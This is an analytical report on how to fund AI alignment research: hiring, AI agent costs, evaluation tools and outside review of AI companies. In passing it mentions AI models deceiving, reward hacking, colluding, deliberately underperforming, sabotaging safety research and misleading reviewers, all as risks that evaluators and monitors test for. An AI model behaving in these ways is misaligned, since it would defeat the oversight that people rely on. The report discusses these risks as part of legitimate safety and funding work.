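None of these arrangements requires anyone to check research findings. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the tests measure honesty. Two reviews come closer to checking findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In October, METR published a review of the written safety argument in one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. If either review reveals a serious flaw, research that relied on the same tests or arguments will need to be rechecked.

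Some of the evaluators' methods would also work for research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because problems such as the Hugging Face attack arise during development. A published paper is also a finished product, and a reviewer who saw only the best of the 1,601 methods in the August study could not tell how many had failed or how the agents had chosen between them. Outside reviewers of automated research therefore need the logs and the failed attempts.

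In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A funder could have a research group's claims tested in the same way, for instance by paying an outsider to test the claim that a method reduces deception without making the model less capable. Apollo also insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work at OpenAI. Readers of a replication also need to know what limited it, because a finding that nobody could fully check looks the same in a summary as one that passed every check.

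The rules on independence also carry over, though imperfectly. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Few alignment researchers own shares in the groups whose papers they review, but many depend on the same few funders or hope to work for the same companies. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is a mixed case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Reporting to those researchers may be the quickest way to get a problem fixed, but it makes Goodfire partly an adviser to the people it is assessing.

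### Would a few organisations be enough?

Even if organisations are necessary for all three jobs, the field may not need more of them, and existing ones may not need more staff. One good research director can look after several agendas within an established group. A few AI companies and governments absorb most of the research, and each new research group gives them more to read. A few strong organisations might therefore be better than many weak ones.

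Independent checking also needs only a few organisations per finding, because the first two outsiders provide most of the benefit. In the earlier example of ten reviewers with a shared blind spot, one outsider cut the share of flaws that everybody missed from 5% to 1.5%. If the outsiders' mistakes are independent of each other, a second would reduce it to 0.45% and a third to about 0.14%.

Agents also let small teams do more. Without AI, three investigators could not have examined 1,300 long records in six days. But they had to rely on agents whose judgement they did not fully trust, so they covered far more material than they could confirm. A larger human team could have checked more of the agents' work, and the same will be true of any group that has to defend its conclusions in public.

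The case for adding organisations is strongest for checking AI companies' work. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, tests models before release, reviews risk reports and investigates incidents. A mistake in its methods could affect what the public hears about both companies, and hiring more people to use the same methods would not fix that. An AI company can hire its own research directors and engineers, but independent checks have to come from outside, and in late 2026 only a handful of experienced evaluators were available.

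## Where should the next grant, hire or computing budget go?

A funder or research director with $1 million for alignment research could spend it on another implementer, an agenda-setter, a tool for evaluating or verifying results, computing power for AI agents, or a new organisation. The case for agendas is a reason to fund the agenda-setter, the tool and the computing power, while the case for organisations is a reason to found a new one and sometimes to hire implementers who can become supervisors.

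### What the money buys

In Hobbhahn's starter package, an implementer costs $100,000 to $300,000 a year. An agenda-setter would cost about $300,000 a year at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists first-stage grants of $200,000 to $2 million from Coefficient Giving for people founding organisations.

The price of an evaluation tool depends on what it measures, but the cost of human review is easy to estimate. The August study required people to inspect at least 2,000 questions and responses. At an assumed five minutes each and $150 an hour, that review would cost at least $25,000, not counting the cost of building the tool.

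| Purchase | Approximate price | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Implementer | $100,000 to $300,000 a year | 3 to 10 years of work |
| Agenda-setter | $300,000 a year | About 3 years of work |
| Evaluation tool | At least $25,000 to inspect 40 benchmarks | Depends on the cost of building them |
| AI agents, April price | $22 an hour, including model training | 45,000 agent-hours |
| AI agents, August price | $4 an hour for the AI model alone | 250,000 agent-hours |
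| New organisation | $200,000 to $2 million to start | Between half of one and five |

The price of agents leaves out the people who check what they produce. Before that expense is added, agents look like a bargain, since even 45,000 hours is about as much as 23 people work in a year. For illustration, we assume that every ten agent-hours need one hour of human review at $150. None of the 2026 experiments measured this ratio.

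| Cost of ten agent-hours and their review | At $22 an agent-hour | At $4 an agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $370 | $190 |
| Review as a share of the total | 41% | 79% |
| Total if the agents' price halves | $260 | $170 |
| Total if review takes half as long | $295 | $115 |

The agents' price is more than 80% lower in the second column, but the total falls by only about half. When agents cost $22 an hour, a funder saves more by finding cheaper agents than by speeding up review. Below $15 an hour, speeding up review saves more, and at $4, halving the review time saves almost four times as much as halving the agents' price.

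*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) provides one of the few reported figures for human supervision. Its agent spent about ten weeks designing neural networks, while a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting it moving again. If the agent ran around the clock, it needed one human hour for every 12 to 24 hours, somewhat less than the assumed ratio. But it spent 90% of that time waiting in queues or training models, so it needed one human hour for every 1.2 to 2.4 hours of its own activity. These figures don't include checking the agent's conclusions, which would take more human time. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

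### When each purchase is the best one

An implementer at $100 an hour, the middle of Hobbhahn's range, costs less than an agent only if each hour of the agent's work needs more than about 30 to 40 minutes of review. This comparison favours the implementer, because it assumes that the two work equally fast and that nobody reviews the implementer. Agents might need that much review on fuzzy work or in a company's most sensitive systems. Otherwise, the best reason to hire an implementer is to train a future supervisor, because the field has too few supervisors. In all other cases, Africa's advice to stop hiring people mainly to implement things applies.

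An agenda-setter is the best use of money for a group whose agents are waiting for good problems or working on poor ones. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) gives an example from two commercial machine-learning systems. After more than 150 attempts, an agent had established that tuning alone could not make one system meet two of its goals at once. A person then solved the problem by adding a step after the system's output, a solution the paper claims the agent could never have reached. The paper also concludes that agents can't be relied on to question their metric. An agenda-setter is a poor use of money if the problems they choose are no better than the ones AI systems could propose, or if nobody has time to check the results.

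An evaluation tool is worth buying if it stays reliable and many projects will use it. In the earlier example of a group of 20, halving the checking time helped as much as adding eight or nine people. A tool that only one project uses is unlikely to repay its cost.

A new organisation makes sense when no existing one is suited to an important job, such as independently checking AI companies. It needs a founder who can choose good problems, and enough time to hire people before the work is due.

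Computing power for agents is worth buying only while more spending keeps improving safety. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into predictable improvements. The August agents left most of the sycophancy gap open. If a group's agents have stopped improving, the group may need a new approach more than additional agent-hours.

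### Automating safety work now

Hobbhahn wanted the field to start automating safety work with the models it already had. He distinguished two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out, with small adjustments for each case. In research automation, AI systems also come up with the ideas.

He thought researchers could already automate many pipelines, such as writing tests of model behaviour, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and labelling the features that interpretability tools find inside it. A group would build each pipeline so that a new model could slot into it on the day of its release. To use a new model to monitor other AI systems, for instance, the group would first prepare tests for collusion, deliberate underperformance and serious misalignment. If the model passed, it could start monitoring straight away. Each generation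 of AI would then help make the next one safer.

Hobbhahn was much more sceptical about research automation in 2025. He expected AI systems to handle well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, then well-scoped projects of four hours, then poorly scoped projects of eight hours or more. By 2026 agents could work for days at a time, but they still needed well-scoped problems.

He recommended preparing for research automation by writing down many well-scoped projects, especially ones that agents could work on in parallel, and by building metrics that are hard to game. Reviewers might have to choose between thousands of proposals, some from systems trying to mislead them, with little time to understand each one. A commenter suggested maintaining a metric like published software, with numbered versions, a public changelog, rewards for anyone who raises the score without a real improvement, and human spot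 checks on 1% or 2% of judgements. This maintenance needs funding after the grant to build the metric runs out.

Hobbhahn also sketched a $2.5 million budget for a small organisation that would automate one safety idea. It includes $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing power for experiments, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, from $6,300 up to $200,000. The funder would pay for larger runs if results improved predictably with spending, and otherwise would close the organisation or try again. This plan spends 60% of the money on computing, whereas his 2023 proposal was mainly about finding places for people. It still involves founding an organisation, so the five purchases can overlap.

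Some readers thought the plan would automate the wrong things. One argued that speeding up empirical alignment research without its theoretical foundations could help AI systems start improving themselves before anyone had an alignment theory that would hold for superintelligence.

### Which research will speed up first

AI will also speed up research that makes AI systems more capable. If that happens first, safety research could fall further behind even while it becomes more productive. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, posted in January 2026, forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

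The forecast rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The forecaster averaged personal ratings with those of three AI models and gave each factor a weight. Averaging the published ratings across the five areas on each side gives:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
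|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Safety research has one large advantage: a shortage of computing power holds it back less, so extra AI labour should help it more. That factor's weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to cancel the overall difference, so moderate changes to it would not alter the result. The result is much less secure against errors in the ratings, which the forecaster produced in about a week and asked readers to take lightly. A commenter observed that the forecast assumes capability research needs little taste. This may be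 true of improvements to today's language models, but it was not true of the ideas that made them possible.

The averages hide some overlap. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 5.9 and AI control 5.8, both higher than improvements to pre-training algorithms, at 5.4. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0, although OpenAI's mathematical results later in 2026 suggest the parts people can state formally deserved a higher rating.

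The forecaster's proposed remedies include building tools for automated safety research, writing detailed proposals, publishing failed experiments so that AI systems can learn from them, and giving safety researchers access to new models a month before capability researchers. In the table, if feedback in safety research were as clear as in capability research, safety's weighted average would rise from 5.2 to 6.4, removing nearly all of the difference between the two fields. This suggests that money would do the most good if spent on evaluation tools, provided that clear feedback is possible for the problems that matter. The forecaster warns that several of the remedies could also accidentally speed up capability research.

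### Research done before automation matures

Money spent this year will pay for research that future AI systems might do better and more cheaply. How much this matters depends on how human and AI research combine. In 2025 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel compared two simple possibilities in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In symbols, with H for the human contribution, A for the AI contribution and R for the total, they are

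additive: R = H + A

multiplicative: R = H × A.

Suppose H is 10 and A is 1,000. One more unit of human work raises the additive total by 0.1%, from 1,010 to 1,011, and the multiplicative total by 10%, from 10,000 to 11,000. The additive model treats people and AI as perfect substitutes, while the multiplicative model has an elasticity of substitution of 1.

If the additive model is right, people's own alignment research will hardly count once AI does most of the work. They should focus on getting safe work out of future systems, or on buying time until those systems arrive. A funder might save money to buy computing power later. In the multiplicative model, people become research managers, and whatever they understand now makes every future agent more useful. Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that they should start on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete. That favours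 hiring and training people now to set research agendas.

A commenter replied that work on scalable oversight would help more, even with one's own favourite problem. The commenter argued that skill at supervising agents would not be scarce for long, but good oversight would benefit everyone by letting people use more powerful models at the same level of risk. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure that risk scientifically without the fundamental research that the commenter wanted to postpone. The commenter later suggested spending the time before automation on problems that people must solve before they can speed up research safely, problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy, and problems that AI could help with after a few years of human work.

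The experiments suggest that different models fit different problems. Starting from human ideas did not help agents that had a clear score, but experienced researchers could see that agents working on open questions had settled for weak hypotheses. The multiplicative model fits the experience of another commenter, who reported that language models were useful only on subjects the commenter already almost understood, because wrong answers were then quick to recognise.

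Hobbhahn expected AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete, but still thought a head start of months or years was worth having. He also listed things that abundant AI reasoning would not speed up much, such as physical security, an organisation's habits, and a company's willingness to give safety work a share of scarce computing power. A funder who expects automation soon should therefore start with these.

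### What groups outside AI companies can do

Hobbhahn's readers disagreed about whether outsiders can automate alignment research. One thought that people who want to do so should first try to join a safety team at a large AI company, because progress needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Another, who was raising money for an outside organisation, replied that donors and governments could supply millions of dollars' worth of computing. This commenter thought the real obstacle was building software to use existing models, which might take more than two years, and that a company would be less willing to help outsiders automate their own agendas.

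The 2026 experiments support the second view for much of the work. Although the agents ran on Claude, they mostly worked on small open models that anyone can download, and each attempt in August needed little computing power. But only Anthropic could discover that the April result did not carry over to its production systems. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* highlights this failure.

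Some programmes now pay for AI labour directly. Manifund reports that Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research, covering researchers' hours and API fees for AI models. Applicants must work at eligible institutions in the United States or Britain. NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An earlier call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered anything from API credits to seed funding for a new organisation.

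Projects funded through the Alignment Project may receive computing power and expert support as well as money, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a contribution of about £5.6 million. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Outside groups evidently want such support, but the number of applications does not show how many of them could use computing power well.

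### Where AI companies could find more computing power

AI companies control far more computing power than any grant could buy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, cites Anthropic figures showing that safety accounted for about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. Gan asks whether a company that wants to do more safety research should serve its customers less or slow its capability research.

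The model has a single company, which starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of AI. The speed of learning, compared with its starting speed, is

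y = ½ + ½√(s / s₀),

where s is safety's share of computing power and s₀ is its starting share of 5%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, they get less service during the 18 months. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends. The better source depends on how much of that freed power customers could use: customers if their share would rise above 63.5%, and capability research if it would stay below. This threshold changes with the circumstances. By Gan's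 reading of one company's accounts, at least 73% of its computing expenditure goes on things other than paying customers, which would make capability research the better source even if customers could use everything that became free.

If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the company does more of the extra safety research early on, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan says these are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that a regulator can tell safety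 research from capability research and enforce the shares.

More importantly for choosing what to fund, nobody in the model has to check the research, so safety knowledge grows with computing power even if people can't tell which results are right. If review is the main constraint, extra computing would reduce risk by less than the model predicts, and a company would also have to pay for evaluation. Gan's result is most useful for designing a rule for AI companies and gives little help to a grantmaker deciding whether to buy computing power for an outside group.

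### Funders' own shortage of reviewers

In late 2026 funders were asking how to spend much larger sums and still tell good proposals from bad ones. Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, had raised a version of this question in *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk at The Curve. He estimated that spending on AI was 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, and expected that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety. By September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* had named Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels expected for the new money.

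Coefficient Giving was already struggling to spend what it had. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with staff time as its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for its AI teams, claims that tens of billions of dollars are waiting on a tiny number of advisers. A recruitment post may overstate the shortage, but Cotra described the same funder similarly in 2023, when it had much less money to give.

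Coefficient Giving has responded by making larger and faster grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power, and gave $160 million to Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far. A grant of that size takes far less work to evaluate per dollar than 160 grants of $1 million, but a mistake about it costs far more.

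Coefficient Giving, which set a higher bar for founders in 2023, now offers a bounty for finding them. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, on the grounds that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and that talented people are the bottleneck. According to Manifund, it automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated. AI has made proposals easier to write, which worsens the shortage of people who can judge them.

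Funders also have to decide when to spend. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for early grants even if much more money is coming, because large donors need established organisations to give to, and those take time to build. This is a good reason to fund organisations and supervisors early. It applies less to agent-hours, which a group can buy when it needs them and which may be cheaper by then.

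A third consideration is what would happen without the grant. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Funding Strategy Week 2025* (2025) argued that an intervention's overall cost-effectiveness often matters less than how its funding would otherwise be used. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for reducing faults that annoy customers, so by the same reasoning, outside money probably adds more where they have little incentive to pay, such as tests for failures that customers never notice and checks on the companies' own claims.

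### The choice in eight situations

The next table applies both arguments to different situations. A "short time" means less than about two years before AI systems could do most of the research themselves, which is too little for most new organisations to become useful. "Inside" means at an AI company. The entries are inferences from the arguments and prices above, and no experiment has compared the purchases directly.

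| Problem | Time | Place | Purchase favoured by the case for agendas | Purchase favoured by the case for organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Short | Inside | Computing power for agents | An implementer to build results into commercial models |
| Measurable | Short | Outside | Computing power if a good test exists, otherwise an evaluation tool | An evaluation tool for an existing independent group |
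| Measurable | Long | Inside | An evaluation tool to reuse on future models | An implementer who can learn to supervise agents |
| Measurable | Long | Outside | An evaluation tool that many groups can share | A new organisation to test companies' claims |
| Fuzzy | Short | Inside | An agenda-setter to turn worries into testable problems | An agenda-setter with authority to stop projects |
| Fuzzy | Short | Outside | An agenda-setter to write problems for others' agents | An agenda-setter at an existing group |
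| Fuzzy | Long | Inside | A verification tool that helps people judge arguments | An implementer who can learn to judge research |
| Fuzzy | Long | Outside | An agenda-setter with several years of funding | A new organisation led by someone with an agenda |
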